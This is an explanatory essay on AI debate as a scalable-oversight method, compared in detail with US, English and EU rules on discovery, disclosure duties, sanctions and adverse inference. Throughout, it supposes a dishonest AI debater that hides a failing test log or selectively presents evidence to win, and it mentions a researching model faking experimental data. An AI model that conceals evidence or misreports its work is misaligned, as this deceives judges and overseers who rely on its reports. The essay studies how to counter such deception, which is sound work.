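# Legal discovery, disclosure duties and adverse inference as models for AI debate

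## AI debate and the problem of evidence that only one side holds

AI debate is a method of training or overseeing AI systems in which two systems, the debaters, argue before a judge and earn reward for winning. The judge is a human or a weaker AI model. The idea comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a paper from OpenAI. It addresses what researchers now call scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to a system whose work the overseer cannot check. A person who rates answers they cannot check ends up rewarding whatever sounds right. A second, equally capable system could find the faults that the person misses, and the reward for winning gives it a reason to point them out.

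AI debate is weak when only the lying debater holds the evidence of the lie. Courts have long dealt with the same problem, since a company that sold a faulty product usually owns the files that show what it knew. Legal systems have procedures for obtaining such files and for drawing conclusions when they are withheld. Some of those procedures might fix this weakness in AI debate.

### The game and its central claim

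In a debate, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting the other's mistakes pass. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. After training, users can take the model's opening answer and skip the argument.

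"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater makes the argument that most weakens the other's case, rather than listing every consideration about either place. The exchange stops when one of them has no reply left that could change the judge's mind. If both are strong players, that one path through the tree of possible arguments gives the judge evidence about the whole tree.

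The case for AI debate rests on one claim by Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, an honest debater should win, because a debater who lies gives its opponent a winning reply.

A mathematical example shows the kind of reply they have in mind. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to $2^{40}$, which is about 1.1 trillion and far too many numbers for the judge to check one by one. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too, and Bob picks a half with a false count. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and after 40 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can check whether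 it is prime.

That last number is a short refutation, a piece of evidence or argument that shows a claim to be false and is small enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If debaters of unlimited power play perfectly, a judge who has only polynomial time (roughly, time that grows manageably with the size of the question) can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. If a single system must instead persuade the judge with one checkable proof, the judge can settle only problems in NP, which most theorists believe to be a much smaller class. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy for what debate between real models might do. The analogy assumes that questions come with some means of certifying the answer, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability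 via Debate* (2026) notes that work on scalable oversight still generally makes this assumption.

Experiments have given the central claim uneven support. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate improved judges' accuracy when debaters could see more than the judge, but not when they could see little or no more. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also describes results as mixed when debaters and judges could see the same information.

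### Why a falsehood can go unrefuted

One reason a debater can fail to refute a false claim is that only the lying opponent holds the evidence against it. This is private evidence, which one side holds and neither the other side nor the judge can see. Irving and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which debaters reveal small parts of a source too large for the judge to read. They say that debate works there only if the revealed part cannot be a lie, and that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never shown.

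In another of their games, both debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob doesn't reveal it, the judge can believe her, because Bob would have revealed the pixel if she had lied. If Bob couldn't see the photograph, the judge could infer nothing from his silence.

Sometimes a refutation exists but nobody finds it. An obfuscated argument, which is a long argument containing an error that neither debater can locate, can survive this way even when both debaters have all the evidence and neither conceals anything.

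Sometimes no short refutation exists. Irving and colleagues describe a simulation with random noise at every step. A dishonest debater chooses the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final outcome is wildly improbable, and its opponent can't point to any single step as false. The opponent might show that some quantity drifts in a way that real noise would not produce, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a quantity exists in general. The opponent might also produce a second plausible run with a different outcome, but a dishonest debater could do the same against an honest one. *The limits of AI safety via debate*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), gives a more everyday example: to get firm evidence on a question of nature versus nurture, a debater might have to run studies over several generations.

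Discovery, the legal procedure by which a party can compel its opponent to hand over evidence before trial, can give a party access to a refutation that only its opponent held. It cannot create a refutation, and it does little about an error that both sides have already read and missed. It can even make the search harder, because a party can hand over a million pages and its opponent may never find the damaging one.

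### A thousand test logs

Suppose debater A alone holds the logs of 1,000 software tests and says that no test failed. A single failing log, about a page long, would refute the claim, and the judge could read it in a minute. But debater B cannot see the logs. B can object that A has offered no proof, but B would make the same objection if every test had passed, so the judge cannot tell from the objection alone whether any test failed.

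A can maintain the lie without forging anything. If one test failed, A still has 999 genuine passing logs and can open as many as the judge is willing to read. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study a related freedom in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. Even under rules that secure a correct verdict, debaters can choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. When only A holds the logs, that choice can also make the verdict wrong.

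Spot checks by the judge are a poor substitute for an informed opponent. If one test in 1,000 failed and the judge opens 20 logs at random, the chance of finding the failure is 2%. If 50 failed, the chance of finding at least one is about 65%, so sampling is likely to catch widespread failure but will usually miss a single serious bug. If B has all the logs, B can search them and the judge only has to read the page B cites.

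Four legal devices could apply to the logs. Discovery would let B demand them. A disclosure duty requires a party to reveal certain evidence without being asked, including evidence that hurts its own case, so A would have to volunteer the failing log. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a procedural duty, ranging from paying costs to losing the case. An adverse inference is the conclusion that evidence a party withheld or destroyed would have hurt that party. If A refused to open the logs, the judge would infer that a test failed. None of these devices works on its own, because B has to know that the logs exist to ask for them, and if A hands over 999, somebody has to notice that one is missing.

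### When debaters hold different evidence

In the original proposal, the problem hardly arises between the debaters, because Irving and colleagues have one model play both sides with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). They also consider letting each debater read the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which would make an intentional lie trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. The debate protocol that Holland and colleagues analyse also starts by giving all parties the same input, program and oracle (a source of outside answers, such as human judgement or search results).

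Most experiments have also given both debaters the same evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let both debaters read a short story that the judge could not. Only the judge lacked the text, so either debater could quote whatever the other left out.

Michael and colleagues also list complaints about adversarial litigation, including that advocates can keep much of their evidence secret before trial, which encourages "trial by ambush". They suggest that AI debate might remove differences in access to information by using the same model on both sides. This seems right for knowledge stored in the weights, but it does not cover anything a copy picks up afterwards. Two copies hold different evidence once they run different tools, retrieve different files or work in separate contexts (the text a model has before it when it answers).

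Such set-ups already appear in the research literature. *MAD-Fact* (2025) describes a system in which several AI agents debate the factual accuracy of long texts, and one of its rule sets lets each agent decide whether to look up outside sources before it first speaks. Buhl and colleagues describe a more consequential case. One copy of a model runs experiments in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. A separately trained "checker" version then debates questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every round.

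Buhl and colleagues want to rule out faked experimental data, among other kinds of sabotage, but a checker that sees only the paper is in the same position as B with the test logs. The developers also reset the datacentre after each run, so the raw records are lost unless someone has arranged to keep them. The plan also puts the researching copy's individual actions through debate, which should narrow the gap in evidence if the debaters in those rounds can see what the actions produced.

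Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, give a rough estimate of how much accuracy a judge loses when debaters don't know each other's evidence. In their model, every argument is verifiable, the side that ought to win typically has more arguments, and the judge announces in advance the rule for picking the winner. If each debater can see what the other could show, the judge's smallest achievable error falls faster than any power of the ratio of the weaker side's arguments to the stronger side's. If they can't, the best general upper bound on the error falls only in proportion to that ratio.

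Their rule for the private case is to announce a random ranking of all possible arguments and favour whoever plays the higher-ranked one. If the side that should win has 32 arguments, the other side has 8, and each plays one, the wrong side holds the top-ranked argument 8 times in 40, so the rule errs 20% of the time. This guarantee doesn't help with the test logs, because A has 999 passing logs to play and B has none, while the truth depends on the one log that A will never play.

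### Proposals to learn from the law

Irving and colleagues suggested that AI researchers study courts when they first proposed AI debate. They call adversarial debate between humans a useful analogy and single out legal argument, in which experts explain details to people with no knowledge of the field. They say that a better understanding of when legal arguments lead to the truth would inform the design of debates between machines. They also note that an AI debater, unlike a lawyer, chooses which answer to defend. Both debaters may choose the same answer, so neither has to defend a lie.

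The contrast is weaker in practice. Irving and colleagues assigned one debater to lie in their own image experiment, and Michael and colleagues assigned sides to their human debaters. Even a debater that is free to be honest may also be rewarded for lying. A may admit the failing test, but if it is rewarded for winning and B can never expose the log, it has little reason to do so.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, compared AI debate with evidence law in *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* (2020), a post on the Alignment Forum. He chose evidence law because trials, like AI debates, put high-stakes arguments before a human who decides the facts. Parliamentary debates and election campaigns are similar, but they restrict speakers less and are less focused on finding the truth.

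The US Federal Rules of Evidence admit relevant evidence by default, which means evidence with any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Most of the law consists of exceptions to this default, many of which reflect the fallibility of the people deciding the facts. The court may exclude relevant evidence if, for example, the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Other rules restrict the use of a person's character to prove how they acted, or the use of out-of-court statements. O'Keefe suggested that developers could draw on this body of experience to train debaters not to make certain types of argument, or that a mediator could use it to screen out such arguments before the judge sees them.

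Both uses concern admissibility rules, which keep material from the judge. With A's logs, the judge sees too little, so the post offers the general idea of borrowing from courts more than a remedy for private evidence. A newsletter writer who summarised the post called the idea eminently sensible but warned that rules specialised for deciding guilt may not generalise. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) continue the wider programme in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, which proposes legal concepts as a "structural blueprint" for problems of reliability, trust and cooperation in AI systems.

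A commenter on O'Keefe's post questioned its premise, suggesting that rules of evidence may have evolved to serve the legal system's purposes, which relate to truth in a complicated way, and that the people who changed the rules may have been wrong about which evidence leads to bad decisions. O'Keefe replied that truth is the stated goal of the rules and explains most of their content, including the low bar for relevance, the even looser standards for discovery, and most of the exclusions. In O'Keefe's view, other parts of the legal system mostly serve its other goals. For instance, time limits on bringing a case serve finality, and the demand for proof beyond reasonable doubt reflects a preference for punishing too few people over too many. O'Keefe granted some exceptions, such as attorney-client and marital privileges, but added that courts interpret these narrowly because they run contrary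 to truth-seeking.

That is a good answer about what the rules are for. It does not resolve the commenter's other doubt, because a rule meant to find the truth can fail to do so, and only evidence about what courts and parties actually do could settle whether it succeeds. The concession about privileges also matters more for discovery than O'Keefe's brief treatment suggests, because a privilege entitles one side to keep evidence from the other.

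## What court rules require parties to disclose and what courts infer from silence

Suppose the 1,000 test logs belong to a carmaker that tested its automatic braking software before selling a car. The software failed one test. After the sale, the car fails to brake automatically, and the crash injures the driver. She sues in a US federal court, knowing only that the brake did not work.

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern her case. Rules 26 to 37 give her several ways to obtain the failing log, but nearly all require her to ask for it (reprinted in Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026, *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*).

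### How the driver can get the logs

The carmaker may have to keep the logs before anyone asks to see them. Under US case law, a party must preserve relevant information once it reasonably anticipates litigation. A letter from the driver's lawyer would trigger this duty, and news of the crash might. The Rules Committee, which drafts the federal civil rules, considered specifying when the duty begins and how far it extends, but concluded in a 2014 report that no detailed rule could fit the variety of federal cases. In practice the carmaker should switch off any automatic deletion and issue a "litigation hold", an instruction to staff to stop deleting anything relevant.

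Soon after the case begins, the two sides meet to plan discovery. Within 14 days of that meeting, each side must make initial disclosures. These only have to name the people, and include copies or descriptions of the documents, that the side "may use to support its claims or defenses". So the carmaker can list its 999 passing logs and leave out the failing one without breaking this rule. The list may still help the driver. If the carmaker describes the documents only by category and location ("brake test records, engineering server"), she learns what to ask for.

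The *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (1991) would have required each party to name everyone likely to have information that "bears significantly on any claim or defense", whichever side it helped. A narrower version took effect in 1993, although district courts could opt out and many did. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented from its adoption, objecting that it would make lawyers use their professional skills to serve their opponents. An amendment in 2000 limited the duty to material supporting the disclosing party's own case.

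A lawyer must sign the initial disclosures, certifying that they are complete and correct to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. "Complete" here covers only material that supports the party's own case. If the certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the court must sanction the lawyer, the client or both. When signing an answer to the other side's later requests, the lawyer certifies less, roughly that the answer follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable. A separate provision requires a party to correct an earlier answer if it learns that the answer was materially incomplete.

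The driver's main tool is a document request under Rule 34. She asks for all records of tests on the braking software, and the carmaker has 30 days to respond. If it objects, it must give its reasons and state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. Without that statement, she could not tell whether the carmaker had used an objection to withhold something, such as the log of a failed test. The carmaker must hand over the documents as it ordinarily keeps them or sorted to match her request, which makes it harder to bury one page among thousands. Rule 34 also lets her test or sample items in the carmaker's possession, so she may be able to run the software herself.

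She can also send the carmaker up to 25 written questions, such as whether any test failed, and it must answer them under oath. Or she can ask the carmaker to admit that a test failed. If it does not reply within 30 days, the law automatically treats the fact as admitted. If the carmaker refuses to admit the fact and she later proves it, the court must usually make the carmaker pay what the proof cost her.

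Finally, she can take depositions, in which people answer questions under oath before trial. Each side can normally take ten, lasting at most one day of seven hours each. If she names the carmaker itself, it must choose someone to testify about everything known or reasonably available to it. This stops it from sending an employee who has never seen the logs. Its lawyer can object to a question, but the employee still has to answer unless the lawyer is protecting a privilege, enforcing a limit set by the court or asking the court to end or limit the deposition.

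With all of these tools, the driver can obtain only material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the discovery would help to resolve the case, and whether its burden outweighs its benefit. The access factor favours the driver, since the carmaker holds almost everything. A thousand one-page logs are cheap to copy, but the raw sensor data behind them might not be. The carmaker can decline to search electronic sources that it identifies as too costly to reach, such as old backups. The court can still order the search if the driver shows good cause.

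### Privilege and private inspection

Suppose an engineer saw the failed test and emailed the carmaker's lawyer to ask whether the company could be sued. Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, would normally let the carmaker withhold the email, but it would not cover the log. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege protects communications and not the facts behind them, so the engineer would still have to say, if asked, whether the test failed.

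A separate protection covers documents that a party prepares for litigation. The driver can overcome it if she has a substantial need for the material and cannot get an equivalent without undue hardship. Even then, the court must protect the lawyers' opinions and legal theories.

To withhold the email, the carmaker has to claim the privilege and describe the document well enough for the driver to assess the claim, without revealing the protected content. Lawyers call the resulting list a privilege log. An opponent can learn from it that evidence exists without reading that evidence, which debater B in the earlier example could not do.

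If the driver doubts the description, she can ask the court to read the email without showing it to her, a procedure called *in camera* review. She may suspect, for instance, that the carmaker used its lawyer's advice to further a fraud, which would end the privilege. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a party in her position must first offer enough facts to support a reasonable, good-faith belief that the review may reveal evidence of a crime or fraud.

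Private inspection works well when the question is simple, such as whether an email asks for legal advice, but less well when the judge needs an expert opponent to point out what matters. A trial judge who reads a technical log alone may miss the line that the driver's engineer would have spotted. For trade secrets, courts can instead issue an order that limits who sees the material and how they may use it. The driver's lawyers and experts might read the source code on condition that they show it to nobody else, so an informed opponent can still examine it.

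### From a refused request to losing the case

Suppose the carmaker hands over 999 logs, and the driver notices that the file numbers skip from 611 to 613. Her lawyer must first try in good faith to resolve the gap with the carmaker. If that fails, she can file a motion to compel, asking the court to order the carmaker to produce log 612. The court must then treat an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer. If she wins, the carmaker or its lawyer usually has to pay the cost of her motion. If she loses, she or her lawyer may have to pay the carmaker's costs. That risk discourages speculative motions and perhaps some justified ones.

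If the carmaker disobeys the order, Rule 37 lets the court choose among several sanctions. The list below runs roughly from mild to severe, though the rule itself does not rank them.

| Sanction | What it would mean in the driver's case |
|---|---|
| Costs | The carmaker, its lawyer or both pay what the disobedience cost the driver. |
| Exclusion of evidence | The carmaker cannot use its passing logs at trial. |
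| Facts taken as established | The court treats it as settled that a test failed. |
| Loss of a defence | The carmaker cannot argue that the software was safe. |
| Struck pleadings | The court removes some or all of the carmaker's written defence. |
| Default judgment | The carmaker loses without a trial on whether it is liable. |

The court can also hold the carmaker in contempt or pause the case until it obeys. If the driver disobeyed instead, the court could dismiss her claim, which is the equivalent of a default judgment against the carmaker.

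Some of these sanctions address concealment better than others. Rule 37 normally bars a party from using evidence that it should have disclosed earlier. That deters a party from surprising its opponent with a helpful document at trial, but the carmaker never wanted to use log 612 and loses nothing if the court excludes it. Treating the failed test as established is more effective, because the driver then doesn't need the log to prove it.

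The Supreme Court has tied this sanction to an inference about the withheld evidence. In *Insurance Corp. of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinée* (1982), insurers repeatedly failed to produce documents about their business contacts with Pennsylvania, and the trial court treated the contacts as established. The Supreme Court upheld the order, relying on an older decision that had treated a refusal to produce important evidence as an admission that the defence lacked merit. On this reasoning, the sanction punishes disobedience, but the refusal is also some evidence that the court's finding is correct.

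### Adverse inference from a missing jewel to deleted files

English courts drew this kind of inference long before the Federal Rules existed. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel in a setting and took it to a goldsmith's shop to have it valued. The goldsmith's apprentice took out the stones and offered the boy three halfpence. When the boy refused, the apprentice returned only the empty socket, and the boy sued. Chief Justice Pratt told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was not of the finest quality, they should presume the strongest case against him and value it as the best.

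The boy did not have to prove the stones' value, but he had shown that the jewel existed and that the goldsmith's shop had taken the stones, and the socket showed their size. The jury heard what a jewel of the finest quality that fitted the socket would be worth. The goldsmith could have defeated the presumption by producing an inferior stone.

US courts later split over what justifies the inference. Some treated it as a conclusion about the evidence, because people who destroy a document to keep it from an opponent usually do so because it would hurt them. In *Aramburu v. Boeing* (1997), a federal appeals court therefore required bad faith, since carelessness does not suggest that a party knew its case was weak. Other courts used the inference to restore a fair balance between the parties. Another appeals court took this view in *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002), reasoning that the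 party that lost the evidence should bear the risk that it was unfavourable, even if that party was only negligent.

The current Rule 37(e), in force since December 1, 2015, settled the dispute for electronically stored information but does not change the law on physical evidence. Joseph's *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in *Judicature*, describes how severe that law can be. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), the plaintiff failed to preserve the car at the centre of the claim, so the carmaker never got to examine it. The appeals court upheld dismissal of the claim, reasoning that even without bad faith, dismissal may be necessary if the loss leaves a defendant unable to defend itself.

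Under Rule 37(e), a court may act on lost electronic evidence only if a party had a duty to keep the information, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the information cannot be recovered or replaced through further discovery. If the loss harmed the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. The court must find that the party meant to stop its opponent from using the information in the lawsuit before it may presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or end the case. With that finding, the court does not need separate proof of harm.

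The legal consequences of losing a log depend on when and why it was deleted. If the carmaker's server automatically deleted log 612 a year before the crash, when nobody had reason to expect a lawsuit, the carmaker broke no duty. If staff forgot to switch off automatic deletion after the driver's lawyer wrote to them, the court can repair the harm but cannot presume that the log showed a failure. If an engineer read the lawyer's letter and then deleted the log so that the driver would never see it, and the court attributes that intent to the carmaker, it can presume that the log showed a failure.

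The Rules Committee gave four reasons for requiring intent. The main one was that a court cannot tell from a party's negligence what a lost file contained. Someone who forgets to switch off deletion may lose helpful and harmful files alike, so an adverse inference could sway the case in a way that the lost evidence never would have. The committee also thought the inference too heavy a penalty for an increasingly common kind of loss, especially among people with little technical knowledge. It had heard from organisations that spent millions of dollars preserving data for lawsuits that might never come, partly because they feared that a court would later call some loss negligent. Finally, electronic information often exists in several places, so losing one copy tends to do less damage than losing a physical object.

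The committee is right that carelessness alone is weak evidence of what a file contained. But a company with damaging records benefits from careless record-keeping, and the intent requirement lets it keep part of that benefit. The opponent also has to show why a file it has never seen would have mattered. Public commenters raised this problem during drafting, and the committee responded by not specifying which side must prove harm.

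Measures meant to repair harm can also overlap with those that presume lost evidence was unfavourable. Joseph notes that, without any finding of intent, a court may still treat facts as established, bar a defence or let the jury hear evidence about the loss. A ruling that a test failed would hurt the carmaker more than an instruction that the jury *may* presume log 612 was unfavourable. In its official note, the committee cautions courts not to let curative measures have the effect of the severe ones that require a finding of intent, but this caution cannot remove the overlap.

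Rule 37(e) also does not apply if the engineer deletes log 612 on purpose but a supplier has a copy, because nothing is lost. The court would have to use other powers, such as its power to penalise a false answer to a discovery request.

Rule 37(e) also does not cover evidence that a party still has and chooses not to present. Courts can still give the traditional instruction on missing evidence in that situation. That situation more closely resembles a debater that holds 1,000 logs and opens only 999.

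### What makes silence count

Courts describe the conditions for an adverse inference differently, but four recur. The party must have controlled the evidence, and the evidence must have been relevant to a disputed point. If the evidence no longer exists, the party must have had a duty to keep it. There must also be no convincing innocent explanation for its absence.

A party can control evidence it doesn't physically possess, so it may be held responsible for the loss of evidence it could have obtained by asking. Joseph describes a company that went through bankruptcy and split in two. One successor kept the liability for a pending lawsuit, while the other took the business and the files and then lost many of the files in a computer upgrade. The court drew the adverse inference against the first successor, partly because an agreement between the two gave it a right to the files.

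Relevance is harder to establish because nobody can examine the missing evidence, so courts infer it from the circumstances. Deliberate destruction suggests that the evidence mattered, particularly if it happened during the lawsuit. Courts often assume serious harm if the missing item is central to the case, such as a defective product. The innocent explanation is often routine, such as scheduled deletion, a flood or a former employee's laptop. Whether a court accepts it depends partly on what the party knew at the time.

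The UK Supreme Court has resisted turning such considerations into a formal test. In *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021), Lord Leggatt wrote for a unanimous court that drawing an inference from a witness's absence is "just a matter of ordinary rationality", and that tribunals should use common sense "without the need to consult law books". The relevant questions, he wrote, include whether the witness was available, what they could reasonably have been expected to say, what other evidence bears on the same point and how much the point matters to the case.

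Mr Efobi, a Nigerian-born postman with computing qualifications, applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 management and IT jobs at Royal Mail and brought a claim for race discrimination. Royal Mail called two managers who knew how recruitment generally worked, but nobody who had rejected him. He argued that the employment tribunal should have held the absence of those decision-makers against the company.

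Leggatt first asked precisely what the tribunal should have inferred. Efobi's lawyers said it should have inferred that the successful applicants were of a different race and that the recruiters knew Efobi's race when they rejected him. Leggatt saw no reason to expect an employer to call a witness to show the successful applicants' race, just in case the witness remembered something useful to the other side. As for whether the recruiters knew Efobi's race, the tribunal had found that Royal Mail received thousands of applications and that there was no reason to think anyone had looked at Efobi's place of birth. Even together, the two inferences would have shown only that people of different races had different outcomes, which is not enough to establish discrimination.

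To win on appeal, Efobi had to show that no reasonable tribunal could have declined to draw the inference. That test is very hard to meet, so the decision does not show that drawing the inference would have been wrong. The case is still useful because it shows why a party seeking an inference should say what the missing evidence would prove. A court can compare a specific claim such as "log 612 records a failure" with the other evidence, which it cannot do with a vague claim like "they are hiding something". Economic models make the same comparison with probabilities.

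Efobi's case also involved a different remedy for one-sided evidence, which is to shift the burden of proof. Usually only the employer knows why it rejected an applicant. So under the Equality Act 2010, if a claimant proves facts that could point to discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate, and it loses if it says nothing. Before the burden shifts, the tribunal cannot hold the lack of an explanation against the employer, although it may sometimes draw other inferences from a missing witness.

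### Where the law forbids the inference

Courts sometimes forbid jurors to draw inferences from silence, even when it may be informative. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), a murder defendant chose not to testify. The prosecutor told the jury that the victim was dead and could not tell her side of the story, and that the defendant would not tell his. The trial judge also told the jurors that they could consider the defendant's failure to explain facts he knew. The US Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to testify against themselves in criminal cases, forbids both the prosecutor's comment and an instruction that silence is evidence of guilt, because they penalize the defendant for using a constitutional right.

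The Court acknowledged that jurors might draw their own conclusions from a defendant's silence, but distinguished this from a court turning the silence into evidence. The rule protects defendants from state pressure, though it may make verdicts less accurate. In England, by contrast, a 1994 statute allows courts to draw inferences from a defendant's silence in some circumstances, although silence alone cannot support a conviction.

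US courts have more freedom to draw inferences from silence outside criminal trials. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), prison officials accused a prisoner of inciting a disturbance and told him that he could stay silent at his disciplinary hearing, but that they could hold his silence against him. The Supreme Court allowed this. It treated the hearing as non-criminal and said that the Fifth Amendment does not forbid adverse inferences against parties to civil cases who refuse to testify when faced with evidence against them. It also noted that the prison could not punish him based on his silence alone.

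If the carmaker's engineer refused to testify in the driver's lawsuit for fear of prosecution, a court could sometimes let the jury draw an adverse inference. It would generally not allow one from a valid claim of attorney-client privilege, because people would be less willing to consult lawyers if keeping the conversation private counted against them.

### Duties to volunteer harmful evidence

A duty to volunteer harmful evidence can work even when the opponent does not know the evidence exists, as long as the party with the duty obeys it.

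US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the defence. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery but said his companion had done the killing. His lawyer asked to see the companion's statements, and the prosecution withheld the one in which the companion admitted to the killing. The Supreme Court held that withholding favourable evidence after such a request violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Later decisions extended the duty to cases in which the defence makes no request, and defined evidence as material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. The prosecutor has to apply that test before trial, often without knowing what the defence will argue, and has an interest in deciding that the evidence would make no difference.

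England's Business and Property Courts, which hear large commercial disputes, impose a comparable duty on private parties. Practice Direction 57AD requires each side to disclose "known adverse documents". These are documents that the party knows about, that are or were in its control, and that damage its own case or support its opponent's. The duty applies even without a disclosure order, but it does not cover privileged material. A company must take reasonable steps to check whether the people responsible for the events or for running the case know of any such documents. Under this rule, a carmaker that knew about log 612 would have to disclose it.

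This duty covers only harmful documents that a party already knows about. It does not require a search, so a carmaker whose responsible staff never looked at the test results may have nothing to volunteer. That makes the duty inexpensive to meet, but it also gives a party some reason not to look. A court can address this by separately ordering a search.

US lawyers owe a narrower duty of candour to the court. Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which states base their own rules, bars lawyers from knowingly making a false statement to the court or offering evidence they know is false. Suppose the carmaker's lawyer calls an engineer who testifies that every test passed, and the lawyer then learns about log 612. The lawyer must try to correct the testimony and, if necessary, tell the court, even if the information would otherwise be confidential.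 Lawyers must also disclose binding legal authority against their client if the other side has not mentioned it.

Rule 3.3 does not generally require lawyers to volunteer harmful facts. A lawyer who presents 999 passing logs, without suggesting that they are the full set, probably complies. The duty is much stronger when the other side is absent, for instance when a party asks for an emergency order without notice. The lawyer must then tell the court every material fact it needs for an informed decision, including the harmful ones, because there is no opponent to supply them as the ordinary rule assumes.

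The completeness rule, Federal Rule of Evidence 106, deals with selective quotation. If the carmaker reads out a sentence in which an engineer calls the brakes reliable, the driver can insist that the jury also hear the next sentence, in which the engineer mentions a failed test. She can also require a separate statement if fairness requires the jury to consider both together. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has covered unrecorded oral statements, and the carmaker cannot block the addition as hearsay. But the driver can only ask for the missing words if she knows about them.

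### Failure to disclose under the EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, writes a consequence for non-disclosure into product liability law. It covers products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt it into national law, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports. ActuIA adds that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money that the agent loses.

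If the driver sued under these rules, she would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. If she then requested it, the court would require the carmaker to disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court could protect trade secrets, and it could order the carmaker to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which would help if the carmaker answered her request with a million pages of raw data.

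If the carmaker fails to disclose the relevant evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. This is firmer than the common-sense approach in *Efobi*, where the tribunal could decline to draw an inference. Unlike Rule 37(e), the article does not mention intent. The driver must still prove that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury, although the court will presume causation if such a defect typically causes that kind of injury. The carmaker can rebut either presumption.

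The rule is less clear about deleted evidence. The duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a log that the carmaker erased before the lawsuit may no longer fit that description. A national court could read the words narrowly, which would reward early deletion, or it could apply its own law on spoliation. Another provision may help the driver in either case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect even if the carmaker has disclosed its evidence.

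## What court records show about cost, enforcement and hidden evidence

The driver has a good chance of getting log 612 if the carmaker obeys the rules, and several remedies if she catches it disobeying. But the rules alone don't show how often parties obey them or how often violations are caught. Most of the available figures come from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, and they are much more informative about the cost of discovery than about what parties hide.

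### What discovery costs

*National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey* (Lee and Willging, 2009) asked lawyers about a federal civil case each had worked on that ended in the last quarter of 2008. About 47% of those invited replied. The median cost of the whole case, including lawyers' fees, was $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants. Discovery made up 20% of that cost for the median plaintiff and 27% for the median defendant. Median discovery spending was 1.6% of the amount at stake for plaintiffs and 3.3% for defendants.

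Some cases cost far more, with totals at the 95th percentile of $280,000 for plaintiffs and $300,000 for defendants. But discovery was fairly cheap in the ordinary case, and more than half of the lawyers said its cost was about right for what their client had at stake.

Lawyers describe discovery as more expensive when asked about litigation in general than when asked about their own cases. In a survey by the American Bar Association's Section of Litigation, its group for trial lawyers, 82% agreed that discovery is too expensive. The median estimate was that discovery takes up 70% of the cost of cases that never reach trial. This survey reached different lawyers from the Federal Judicial Center's, and the bar association's members may handle larger cases. But part of the gap probably arises because lawyers asked about discovery in general are likely to think of the worst example. In the Federal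 Judicial Center's survey, plaintiffs' lawyers thought discovery should typically take 33% of total costs and defendants' lawyers said 40%, both higher than the shares they reported from their own cases.

These numbers are old. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019) asked lawyers similar questions a decade later, but only 91 replied, too few to show whether costs had changed.

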